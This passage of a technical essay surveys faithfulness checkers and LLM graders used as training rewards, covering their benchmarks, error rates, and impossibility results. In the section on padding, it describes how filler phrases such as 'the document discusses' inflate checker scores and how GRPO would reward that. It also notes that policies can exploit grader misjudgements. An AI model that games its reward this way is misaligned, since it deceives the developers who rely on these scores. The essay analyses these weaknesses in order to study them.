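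HallDetect uses a compromise, the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. If four claims score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.70 and the geometric mean is 0.52, so the weak claim counts for more. Oukelmoun and colleagues flag the whole answer if any claim scores 0 or below, which happens when the evidence against it is at least as strong as the evidence for it. Answers that pass can still receive different scores, but one wrong verdict can make a good answer fail.

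Another option is to give one verdict on the whole answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which concerns factuality, gives a reward of 1 if a comparison with retrieved documents finds no contradiction, and 0 otherwise. The paper argues that this is less noisy than a graded score. A single verdict also avoids compounding the errors of 20 separate checks. However, a test for contradictions would be too lenient for faithfulness, because it would pass any invented detail the context does not mention.

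The 36% figure depends on the errors being independent, and real errors probably cluster, for example where a context is badly written. If all the errors fell on the same answers, 95% of faithful answers would pass. If errors are independent, then for a faithful answer of 20 claims to pass 90% of the time, the checker can wrongly reject at most about one supported claim in 190.

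## Entailment models that check claims against a text

After splitting an answer into claims, a developer often uses a checker to decide whether the context supports each one. A checker is a model trained to give the probability that a text supports a statement. Most checkers come from research on natural language inference (NLI), and they use little enough compute to score thousands of claims. However, they make far too many errors for an all-or-nothing reward.

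### Supported, contradicted or neutral

An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns a probability to each of three possible relations between them. For example, the premise might be a museum notice that reads, "The museum opens at ten from Tuesday to Sunday. Children under twelve enter free."

| Hypothesis | Relation |
|---|---|
| The museum is open on Saturday. | Entailment |
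| The museum is closed on Sunday. | Contradiction |
| Adults pay eight euros. | Neutral |

A contradicted claim and a neutral one are both unfaithful, so many checkers merge them into one "unsupported" class. *MiniCheck* does this, and by default accepts a claim if its score is above 0.5. A developer who worries more about accepting invented claims than about rejecting supported ones can raise that threshold.

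Small entailment models need little computation because they output only probabilities. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well small entailment models and prompted language models score claims. The entailment models did as well or better with less than a hundredth of the computation.

### When the context is long

NLI datasets mostly pair one sentence with another, and models trained on them did badly when the premise was a whole article. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) traced the failure to this mismatch. Their method splits the document into sentences, scores pairs of sentences and combines the scores. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets, 5 percentage points better than earlier work. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported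 claims that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

The simplest way to combine the scores is to keep the highest one, since a single supporting passage is enough. But this loses any claim that needs two passages. Suppose a guidebook names the designer of the museum's east wing on page 2 and gives its opening date on page 9. The claim is, "Maria Lind designed a wing that opened in 2008." A good checker might give these scores:

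| Text that the checker reads | Probability of support |
|---|---|
| "Maria Lind designed the east wing." | 0.15 |
| "The east wing opened in 2008." | 0.10 |
| Both sentences together | 0.95 |

The highest score for a single piece is 0.15, so the checker rejects a faithful claim. A better formula would not help, because the false claim "Maria Lind designed a wing that closed in 2012" could produce the same two low scores, and any formula would then give both claims the same result.

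HallDetect, the system by Oukelmoun and colleagues that copies claims word for word, gets round this by cutting the document at several scales. It uses the whole document, then halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths, which makes at most 31 pieces. At least one piece therefore contains both passages, although the checker still has to find them among everything else. A claim's score is

highest P(entailment) in any piece − highest P(contradiction) in any piece

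and the two maxima may come from different pieces. If one piece supports a claim with probability 0.9 and another contradicts it with probability 0.2, the score is 0.7.

HallDetect is strict because it searches 31 pieces of text for a contradiction. A sentence cut off from its surroundings can seem to contradict a claim about something else, and the researchers say the main problem is pronouns separated from their nouns. On one set of news summaries, HallDetect found 96% to 100% of the unfaithful ones, depending on which language model extracted the claims, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were right. The same entailment model, given the whole article and the whole summary at once, found only 52% of the unfaithful summaries, but 83% of its flags were right. HallDetect's F1 was higher, at 0.73 to 0.77 against 0.64. On summaries of dialogue, however, nearly four in five of its flags were wrong.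 The researchers compared it only with methods that run on similarly modest hardware, and they say the most important next experiment is a comparison with MiniCheck.

### From SummaC to MiniCheck

After SummaC, much of the progress came from better training examples. *MiniCheck* cites two papers for the strength of models trained on ANLI, an NLI dataset whose writers tried to fool the models of the time. One of the papers is TRUE, a 2022 comparison of consistency checkers by Honovich and colleagues. AlignScore followed in 2023, with 355 million parameters and 4.7 million training examples from seven tasks.

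MiniCheck improved on earlier checkers in 2024 with 35,000 training examples, 21,000 from ANLI and 14,000 synthetic. Its best version, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the cost. The researchers had noticed that earlier checkers missed parts of a claim and were poor at combining information from different sentences. In their example, one speaker says that some airlines will call weather and labour problems beyond their control, and an expert replies, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines". A summary reports that the airlines call both factors beyond their control "but experts disagree". The summary is unfaithful because the expert disagrees only about labour, and a checker can detect this only by connecting both speakers' remarks.

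### Training labels that no person supplies

Labelling real errors by hand is slow, and annotators often disagree. Developers therefore create errors on purpose, or use a larger model's verdicts as labels. *MiniCheck* mostly does the former, by removing evidence from the document:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into single facts. One might be, "The wing that Maria Lind designed opened in 2008."
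2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, such as the two from the guidebook.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all of these sentences. The claim and this document form a supported example.
4. GPT-4 writes another document without one of the sentences. If a check confirms that the remaining material no longer supports the fact, the claim and the new document form an unsupported example.

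Because the same claim appears with both labels, the checker cannot learn to judge claims without using the document. It is also trained on claims that must be checked against two passages together, which sentence-by-sentence scoring misses. But these documents average only 189 words, so the two passages are never far apart.

A second procedure starts from documents written by people. A program deletes one sentence at a time, and a larger language model judges whether the remaining text still supports each fact. The checker is trained on these judgments as labels, so it also learns that model's mistakes.

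Bai and colleagues plant errors in the claim instead. A language model corrupts each faithful claim in nine ways, for example by swapping two names or merging two people's actions into one. This method produced 15,660 training examples. Human reviewers checked a sample of 100 and accepted 95% of the planted errors as valid.

Planted errors have a drawback that appears when the checker is tested on errors from other sources. The table compares the better of the researchers' two checkers with the best prompted language model on each test.

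| Test | Who made the errors | Trained checker | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| InFi-Check-FG | The same procedure as in training | 92.3% | 64.7% |
| InFi-Check-DS | The same procedure, another model | 81.5% | 45.3% |
| FRANK | Summarization models | 77.2% | 77.1% |
| Six other datasets | Mostly language models | 83.7% | 85.9% |

The first two tests require the model to name the type of error, and the trained checker had been trained on those categories. The FRANK scores are balanced accuracy and those in the last row are macro-F1, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the checker's 28-point lead on planted errors shrinks to almost nothing on naturally occurring ones. The checker evidently learned, in part, how its training errors were made. A high score on synthetic errors is therefore weak evidence of how well a checker will judge a policy's real mistakes.

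### FaithLens: a checker trained with a rule-based reward

A checker labels each claim supported or unsupported, and only one label is correct. A fixed rule can score that answer, so a developer can train a checker much as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on mathematics. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *FaithLens* with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The model also explains its verdicts, which helps users find errors.

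Training starts with ordinary fine-tuning on examples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. For each document and claim from a public collection, DeepSeek writes its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict. The researchers then apply three filters:

1. They discard the example if DeepSeek's verdict differs from the label in the collection.
2. They keep it only if the explanation makes the correct label more probable for the model they are about to train. If the label's probability is 0.6 without the explanation and 0.8 with it, the example stays.
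3. They group the examples by meaning and take the most central one from each group as a probe. A candidate stays if showing it to the model as a worked example improves the model's predictions on at least half of the probes.

The filters cut the set from 52,000 examples to 28,000. The last filter matters because selecting for agreement with the label favours easy examples, which would otherwise crowd out harder ones.

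Reinforcement learning with GRPO follows. For each document d and claim c, the model writes several explanations e, each with a verdict, and each output gets the sum of three rewards:

R_verdict = 1 if the verdict equals the label, otherwise 0

R_explanation = 1 if a second model gives the correct verdict after reading d, c and e, otherwise 0

R_format = 1 if the output has the required tags, otherwise 0

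The second model is an untrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B, chosen because it is a weak judge on its own. If an explanation helps a weak judge reach the right verdict, it presumably contains something useful. CANOE's proxy reward, which came from some of the same researchers, is based on the same idea, but this version improves on it by keeping the judge fixed during training.

An explanation may, however, earn its reward without citing any evidence, since "The document does not support this claim" could be enough to lead the second model to the right verdict. Still, readers who compared 120 of FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's found FaithLens's more helpful in 43% of cases and less helpful in 13%, so its explanations do not seem to be empty. The verdict reward reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as sound reasoning, and with only two possible verdicts, a guess is right about half the time.

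The researchers tested FaithLens on 12 datasets. The scores below are averages of macro-F1.

| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 75.6 |
| MiniCheck, larger version | 7 billion | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | not given | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | not given | 86.1 |
| FaithLens before reinforcement learning | 8 billion | 82.6 |
| FaithLens | 8 billion | 86.4 |

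Reinforcement learning added 3.8 points and raised FaithLens above its teacher, DeepSeek. Its lead over GPT-5.2, then one of OpenAI's newest models, is too small to mean much, but judging 1,200 claims cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. Removing the explanation reward lowered macro-F1 by only 0.7 points. The reward mainly improved the explanations, whose quality GPT-4.1 rated at 90.4 with the reward and 84.7 without it.

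FaithLens does not provide the missing rule for long answers, because its rule compares a verdict with a label, and labels exist only for claims prepared in advance. A policy's new answer has no label, so its score comes from FaithLens itself, which is a learned model and makes errors.

### How accurate checkers are now

The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, by the benchmark's maintainers, argues that checkers have to be cheap because one answer may need many checks. It puts the cost of running the benchmark at up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model.

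Scores on the leaderboard have risen slowly. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck led in 2024 with a balanced accuracy of 77.4% (Bespoke Labs, *Bespoke MiniCheck*). In mid-November 2026 the best published entry, nimble-v4-max, also from Bespoke Labs, scored 79.5% (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026, *GauntletScore*). The top five are all "decision models", which several companies released in 2026 to answer closed questions with probabilities.

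Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, which their company sells, also scored 79.5%. It sends each part of a claim to two commercial decision models. It uses a third model unless both are confident that the claim has support, and counts a contradiction only if two of the models agree. The paper is most useful for reporting the two kinds of error separately.

| System | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
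|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| Reader A alone | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% |
| Reader B alone | 88.4% | 66.3% | 77.3% |

Each reader on its own accepts a third of the unsupported claims. Accuracy also falls as documents get longer. Reader A's balanced accuracy was 80.2% on documents of under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more.

A model can also have high balanced accuracy when most of its rejections are wrong. RAGTruth, the largest of the 11 datasets, has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. Reader A wrongly rejected about 1,100 of the supported claims (7.3%) and correctly rejected about 1,000 of the unsupported ones (78.9%). So more than half of its rejections were mistakes, even though its balanced accuracy was 85.8%. GauntletScore caught more of the unsupported claims, but about two-thirds of its rejections were mistakes.

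These error rates are much too high for an all-or-nothing reward. Reader A wrongly rejects about one supported claim in 14 on RAGTruth. If its errors were independent, only 22% of faithful answers with 20 claims would pass. For 90% to pass, it could wrongly reject only one supported claim in 190, as calculated earlier.

Some of these apparent errors come from flaws in the benchmark. FaithLens uses a cleaned version because an earlier review had judged 9.1% of the examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. Scores on the two versions differ most for ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions. The leading systems all score between 59% and 61% on the original, while FaithLens and GPT-4.1 reach macro-F1 scores of about 80 on the cleaned version. These scores use different measures, but a gap this wide suggests that bad labels lowered the original scores. Current checkers probably make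 fewer errors than the leaderboard suggests, though their error rates are still far above one in 190 even on the cleaned data.

### Whether detection is impossible in principle

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a detector trained only on correct statements must usually fail. The theorem is about factuality in an abstract setting.

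Each world on a list of possible worlds determines which statements are true. One of them is the actual world, but the detector does not know which. An adversary shows it true statements about the actual world one at a time, in any order, as long as every true statement eventually appears. The detector has unlimited computing power and may ask whether a statement is true in any listed world, and whether the language model under test produces it. After each statement it is shown, the detector guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

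The theorem states that a detector can succeed exactly when a learner could identify the actual world from the same examples. One direction is easy, because a learner that has identified the world can check the statements one by one for any that the model produces and the world excludes. For the other direction, the researchers take a list of candidate worlds and treat each as if it were the language model. They drop the worlds that lack a true statement already seen, and use the detector to drop those that contain falsehoods. Eventually, the first remaining world on the list is the right one. Dana Angluin had shown in 1980 that few collections of worlds allow such identification.

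An example in the style of E. Mark Gold, who founded this line of work in 1967, shows why. In world 1 a museum is free on day 1 only, in world 2 on days 1 and 2 only, and so on. In one further world it is free every day. The language model's output is that the museum is free every day. The adversary repeats "free on day 1" until the detector labels the model wrong, which it must do eventually because world 1 may be the actual one. The adversary then adds "free on day 2" and repeats that until the detector again labels the model wrong, and so on for every later day. The detector therefore labels the model wrong infinitely often, even though the museum is free every day and the model was right all along.

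The paper's illustration, in which world i contains the multiples of i, does not work. A learner can identify the world because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far soon becomes i. The proof does not depend on this example.

Labelled falsehoods make detection possible for every countable list of worlds. If the detector sees every statement correctly labelled true or false, it can wait for one that is labelled false and that the model produces. If the model produces any falsehood, the detector will eventually find one, but this amounts to looking up the answer. The theorem sets no limit on how long the wait may be, and it does not cover judging unlabelled claims, which is what a checker is for.

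Neither result applies directly when the model has a context, because the setting has no prompt or document. Karbasi and colleagues leave prompts to future work. One could try to extend the setting by treating each pair of a context and a claim as a single statement, which is "true" if the context supports the claim. A checker then could not, in general, learn from supported pairs alone. But MiniCheck, InFi-Check's checker and FaithLens also train on unsupported pairs, so the impossibility result would not apply to them. The researchers conclude that expert feedback is essential, but their proof requires only correct labels, whoever supplies them. They leave open what happens when some labels are wrong, as some synthetic ones are.

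### Shared words, paraphrase and padding

The practical weaknesses of checkers matter more than the theorem. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen showed that NLI models of the time tended to accept a hypothesis if all its words occurred in the premise. From "The doctor was paid by the actor", such a model would infer "The doctor paid the actor".

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for a similar reliance on surface features in newer checkers. They trained a small classifier to predict human labels from features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confidently right and hard if it was confidently wrong. All six methods they tested, including SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck, did worse on the hard summaries. Some of that drop may come from mislabelled summaries, which would tend to end up in the hard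 group, but the older methods' performance dropped much more than MiniCheck's.

Heavy paraphrase causes the opposite error. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five checkers on 11 datasets and found them biased against answers that heavily reword the source or draw on distant parts of it. Hobbs and Hinson's figures suggest that both problems persist. The table shows Reader A's results on two sets of news summaries.

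| Summaries | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, mostly close to the article's wording | 97.4% | 36.8% |
| XSum, heavily paraphrased | 76.5% | 75.1% |

Reliance on shared words would produce this pattern, but so could the length of the CNN summaries, since one wrong detail is easy to miss among several sentences. GauntletScore, which can check such summaries one sentence at a time, caught 33 of the 57 unsupported ones, while Reader A caught 21.

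This bias also complicates published hallucination rates. Vectara ranks language models with its own checker, HHEM, which scores their summaries of supplied documents. According to Hobbs and Hinson, Vectara's October 2026 table lists rates between 6.5% and 19.2% for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. The newer models may invent more, but they may also paraphrase more freely, which HHEM would also count as hallucination if it shares the bias that Godbole and Jia found.

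Adding only filler to an answer can also raise the score a checker gives it. Ramprasad and Wallace built the fragment "the document discusses" from word pairs common in highly rated summaries. Adding this fragment, or a sentence asserting that the summary matches the document, raised the scores of most of the trained checkers by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error did. In one hand-picked case, MiniCheck's score for an unsupported claim about water rose from 0.005 to 0.49. When GPT-4o mini was prompted to do the same job, its scores hardly changed.

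An increase of 0.15 is enough to steer training. If four equally faithful answers would each score 0.70, but one ends with the phrase and scores 0.85, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. These are the same advantages it would give if only that answer were correct.

The newest checker in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests is the first MiniCheck, so it is unclear how far the latest checkers share this fault. The main experiments on FaithLens, InFi-Check and HallDetect measure accuracy on fixed claims, without added padding. Scoring each claim separately should help, because filler at the end of an answer then cannot raise the score of an invented claim before it. But the filler can still raise the share of supported claims, as other trivial claims can.

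## Language models as graders

A grader is a general-purpose language model instructed to judge answers. It can take the question, the context and the whole answer in a single call, whereas a small checker judges one claim at a time and usually needs other models to prepare the claims. This lets a grader do several things that a checker can't, but it is far from reliable. When Google compared graders with human raters, one of the two graders it chose missed about half of the unfaithful answers.

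### What a grader reads and returns

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, print the full prompt of a grader whose verdicts serve as a training reward. Under this prompt, the grader must label each sentence of the answer as supported, unsupported, contradictory or in no need of support, without using its own knowledge of the world. To label a sentence supported, it must quote a passage that proves it. If there is no clear passage, it must label the sentence unsupported.

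Suppose the context is the museum notice with the opening hours and the free entry for children, and the answer is, "The museum opens at ten on Saturday. Adults pay eight euros. Enjoy your visit!" The grader should quote the opening hours as support for the first sentence, label the second unsupported, and exempt the third. The overall verdict is negative because the second sentence is unsupported.

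An entailment model would probably reject "Enjoy your visit!" too, unless an earlier step had removed it. A grader can also read a long document in one piece, so it can connect a name on page 2 with a date on page 9. It can check a total by doing the sum, and it can tell whether the answer addresses the user's question. Developers can write their decisions on hard cases into the prompt, for example that a dropped hedge always counts as an error. The wording matters, however. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 flagged far more correct answers when its instructions described faithfulness instead of truth.

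### A verdict or a list of errors

A single verdict on the whole answer is easy to turn into a reward, but it doesn't show where the error is. Peisakhovsky and colleagues instead asked models to describe each error in words. In one of their examples, a summary says that Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were both 39 and landed on the Moon on July 16, 1969. According to the source, Armstrong was 38 and July 16 was the launch date, so a model should describe two errors.

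Many earlier methods highlighted the faulty words instead, which makes scoring awkward. Another summary in the study mentions a "record number of sales", although the source doesn't call the number a record. One annotator might highlight the whole phrase and another only "record". If F1 is calculated over characters, a grader that marks only "record" scores just 0.43 against the annotator who marked the whole phrase, even though both found the same error.

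The best of the four models that Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested, all from 2025 or earlier, reached an F1 of 0.67 at finding individual errors. The models did better when they could reason before answering. Asking them for a verdict first, and for a list of errors only if the verdict was negative, tended to make the results worse. The models too rarely judged a summary inconsistent, and they never looked for errors in the summaries they had passed. Wang and colleagues' prompt avoids this problem by having the model label the sentences before it gives a verdict.

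Developers can also train a model to find errors. *HARPO* (2026) trains a model to mark unsupported passages and rewards it for F1 on the marked text and for a correct overall verdict. As with FaithLens, this reward can be rule-based because the errors in the training answers are already labeled, but a policy's new answers don't have these labels.

### Rules written as sentences

A grader can also work through a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. OpenAI used one to train models to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones, and called the result "rule-based rewards". Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, explain that language models were more accurate on narrow questions than when they had to rate a response against a long policy. The method breaks the policy into such questions:

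1. Researchers write propositions about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticizes the user.
2. A grader reads the request and the response and answers yes or no to each proposition. The probability that it gives to "yes" becomes a number φ.
3. A formula multiplies each φ by a weight w and adds the results to the score from an ordinary reward model: R = R_model + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …
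4. To set the weights, the researchers have a model write responses whose ranking they know in advance. For a request that deserves a refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response that complies. They then fit the weights so that the formula reproduces the ranking.

Suppose an apology has a weight of 1 and criticism of the user a weight of −2, and the grader gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. Together they add 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 to the reward.

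The method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback, but it needed a capable grader. On 518 responses that the researchers had labelled by hand, the smallest grader judged 44% of propositions correctly, which is worse than chance, and the largest judged 94% correctly. The researchers had tuned their prompts on these same responses, so the 94% may be slightly too high.

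The criteria in this method are rules in the sense that people wrote them. A developer can change one without collecting thousands of new labels, and can see which one lowered a response's reward. The formula that combines them is also fixed. But a model decides whether each criterion applies, so the reward as a whole is not a fixed program, and a policy can raise its reward by finding responses that the grader misjudges. CRAFT's judge applied much the same idea to faithfulness, using four yes-or-no questions about the model's reasoning.

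OpenAI's criteria depend on the type of request, while *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a new rubric for every question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each list the points that a good answer should cover, and a third model merges the two lists into one of at most 25 points, some required and some optional. A grader then checks which points the answer covers. The score is 0.8 times the share of required points covered. An answer that covers all the required points also gets 0.2 times the share of optional points covered. With five required and four optional points, an answer that misses one required point gets 0.64 even if it covers everything else. An answer with all five required points and one optional point gets 0.85.

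This kind of rubric measures completeness. When the rubric score was the only reward, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters covered 85% of the rubric on document-based questions, up from 60%, but the share of fully faithful answers fell from 44% to 25%. Its answers also contained about three times as many factual sentences. A rubric can protect faithfulness only if some of its criteria test whether the context supports the answer.

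### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, uses graders on long answers and reports how often they agree with people. Each test item has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. People wrote the requests, which include questions, summaries and rewriting tasks in finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first version with 1,719 examples and three graders: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Version 2, from December 2025, keeps the test items but has two newer graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. It scores answers as follows:

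1. Each grader decides whether every claim in the answer either has support in the prompt or needs none. A single unsupported claim makes the whole answer inaccurate.
2. The same two models decide whether the answer properly addresses the request. If it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate however faithful it is.
3. Each grader's score is the share of answers that pass, and the final score is the average of the two.

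Step 2 is meant to stop models from scoring well by saying almost nothing. It disqualifies answers such as the earlier one that blamed a fall in revenue on unnamed "challenges".

To choose the graders, Cheng and colleagues tested several models and two versions of the prompt against human ratings of 320 answers. They report a 79:19 ratio of grounded (faithful) to ungrounded answers, which seems to be a misprint, since their percentages fit 252 grounded answers and 68 ungrounded ones. The counts in the table are based on the 252:68 split, and the last row shows a program that approves every answer.

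| Grader | Prompt | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly flagged (of 252) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | new | 33 | 42 | 75.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5 | new | 46 | 69 | 71.6% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | old | 23 | 19 | 80.0% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | old | 10 | 3 | 80.9% | 56.9% |
| Approve everything | none | 0 | 0 | 78.8% | 44.1% |

Both of the chosen graders are less accurate than the program that approves every answer. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the answers were grounded. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy but caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded answers. The researchers therefore chose their graders by macro-F1, which gives the grounded and ungrounded classes equal weight. With so few ungrounded answers, though, the differences between the top three rows are too small to be meaningful.

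More than half of the flags from each of the two chosen graders were wrong. Some of these apparent mistakes may be borderline cases on which people would disagree too, but it's hard to believe that most are.

### What such errors do to a reward

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in a benchmark's average. Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 245 of the 320 answers, or 76.6%, which is close to the human figure of 78.8%. GPT-5 approved only 64.1%. This cancelling doesn't help when the grader is used as a reward, because a reward has to be right about individual answers.

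GRPO compares answers to the same question, so a grader that is equally harsh on all of them does little harm. The important measure is how much more often the grader passes faithful answers than unfaithful ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 83% of grounded answers and 51% of ungrounded ones, a gap of 32 points. GPT-5 was less accurate but had a larger gap of 40 points, passing 73% of grounded answers and 32% of ungrounded ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate grader in the table, had a gap of only 14 points.

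Suppose a group contains one faithful and one unfaithful answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash errs on them independently at these rates. The faithful answer gets the higher reward 40% of the time, the unfaithful one does 9% of the time, and otherwise they tie. When the rewards differ, then, the faithful answer gets the higher one about four-fifths of the time. Training can make progress with this reward if the errors are random, because they average out over many updates. But if the grader keeps making the same mistake, such as wrongly accepting a certain kind of sentence, the policy will learn to write that kind of sentence.

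### How well newer graders agree with people

Newer models have replaced the graders in FACTS Grounding. In September 2026, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues compared several of these models' ratings with human ratings in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* The models rated the faithfulness of short texts in four languages, each written from one to nine database facts, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers used 540 texts to refine the grading prompt and held out another 108. The kappa in the table gives large disagreements much more weight than small ones.

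| Grader | Kappa, 540 texts | Kappa, 108 other texts | Same score as people, 108 other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.78 | 0.76 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.74 | 0.74 | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.70 | 0.75 | 71% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.56 | 0.35 | 48% |

The best graders agree with people about as well as trained raters agreed with one another in Rashkin and colleagues' studies, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. The scores also penalize omissions and answers in the wrong language, so they don't measure faithfulness alone. DeepSeek came last even though the researchers had used it to tune the prompt, and its agreement fell sharply on the held-out texts.

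A grader can agree well with human raters overall and still have a bias that matters. Kimi K3 gave higher scores than the human raters did, by 0.35 points when the facts in the input were true but by only 0.16 when the researchers had replaced some of them with false ones. The difference is small, but it fits Peisakhovsky and colleagues' finding that models tend to miss unsupported details that match facts learned in training. DeepSeek's scores suggested that false inputs made the writing models less faithful by 0.18 points. Kimi's scores suggested a drop of 0.05, so most of the drop DeepSeek measured was probably due to its own bias.

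Other results from 2026 vary widely with the task. In *SimXAI*, a grader and human annotators agreed about 90% of the time on whether a chatbot had faithfully reported a tool's output. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, GPT-5.6 Sol matched people's verdicts 90% to 93% of the time, but it was judging how fully models had recalled known facts, not whether a text supported their claims. *Unjamming Deferrals* tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, and GPT-5.4's agreement with people on groundedness was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.40. The average scores were almost identical, at 1.67 and 1.63 out of 2, so comparing only the averages would have hidden the disagreement. None of these tests of faithfulness used long documents like those in FACTS Grounding, so they don't show how much graders have improved on that task.

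### Long contexts

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four open models could pick the better of two answers as the context grew. With less than 1,000 tokens of context, most of them did well, and one was right almost every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four were right less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on one of the two tasks. The graders often ignored the required output format or gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict.

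*LongRM* builds long training examples out of short ones. It keeps only the passages needed to judge the answers, has a strong model give a verdict from that short text, and then puts the discarded passages back. The verdict stays as reliable as it was on the short text, but the new grader has to find the evidence among thousands of irrelevant words. In a second stage, several existing reward models score each answer separately, and the grader learns to prefer explanations that fit their consensus.

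This raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 31.3% to 43.9% on the researchers' benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 40.9%. Random choice would score 37.5%, so neither model is good. The benchmark's labels are also doubtful because they come from automatic measures, such as a summary's word overlap with a reference, so a grader can lose points for rightly preferring a faithful paraphrase. The collapse at 4,000 tokens is worrying for anyone who uses a small open model as a grader, but it is weak evidence about the large graders of 2026.

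### Cost

Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with people in Kochelka and colleagues' comparison, but they used Kimi K3 for the main study because Opus was too expensive for grading 102,492 texts. Training needs judgments on a similar scale. *From Refuse to Richness* uses eight answers to each of 64 questions per step, so 100 steps take about 51,200 calls to the grader. At the roughly 1.3 cents per claim that GPT-5.2 cost in the FaithLens comparison, those calls would cost about $650. Long documents would add to this cost, since including a 10,000-token document in every call would require the grader to read 512 million tokens.

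### Graders that judge their own kind

The documents that laboratories publish with new models say less about grading than FACTS Grounding does. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a model card from September, lists hallucinations as a limitation but does not name grounding among its areas of evaluation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test for "input hallucinations", according to the summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. These include inventing the contents of a missing input, which is a narrower fault than misreporting a document that is there.

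Anthropic also relies on its own models as evaluators. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the model as "mostly evaluated by Claude". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects to this practice in that card's alignment tests, since evaluators from one model family may agree only because they share assumptions.

A language model used as a grader may rate its own writing too highly, a bias called self-preference. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this bias as their reason for using graders from two companies. Both graders finished in the top three on grounding, Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9% and GPT-5 with 69.6%, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro with 74.2%. Either self-preference or real ability could explain this result. GPT-5.1, which is closely related to GPT-5, scored only 50.0%, which suggests that being related to a grader doesn't by itself raise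 a model's score much.

Self-preference probably does less harm in training than in a ranking of models. Every answer in a GRPO group comes from the same policy, so a bonus they all receive equally disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The grader may still favour the answers that most resemble its own writing, and the policy would then drift towards the grader's style.

A more basic objection is that a model can't learn much from a grader with the same weaknesses. The usual reply is that grading is easier than writing. To write a faithful summary, a model has to select from the whole document and keep every sentence accurate, while the grader only has to look for evidence for one sentence at a time. If the grader must quote that evidence, a program can check that the quotation appears in the document. Mu and colleagues' finding that models do better on narrow questions also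 supports this reply.

The case for using a language model as a grader is weakest for errors that come from knowledge it shares with the policy. If the policy adds a true fact from memory, a grader that knows the same fact is likely to let it pass, even when it would be easy to see that the document doesn't contain it. Very long documents also weaken the case, because the grader has to search the same text as the policy.

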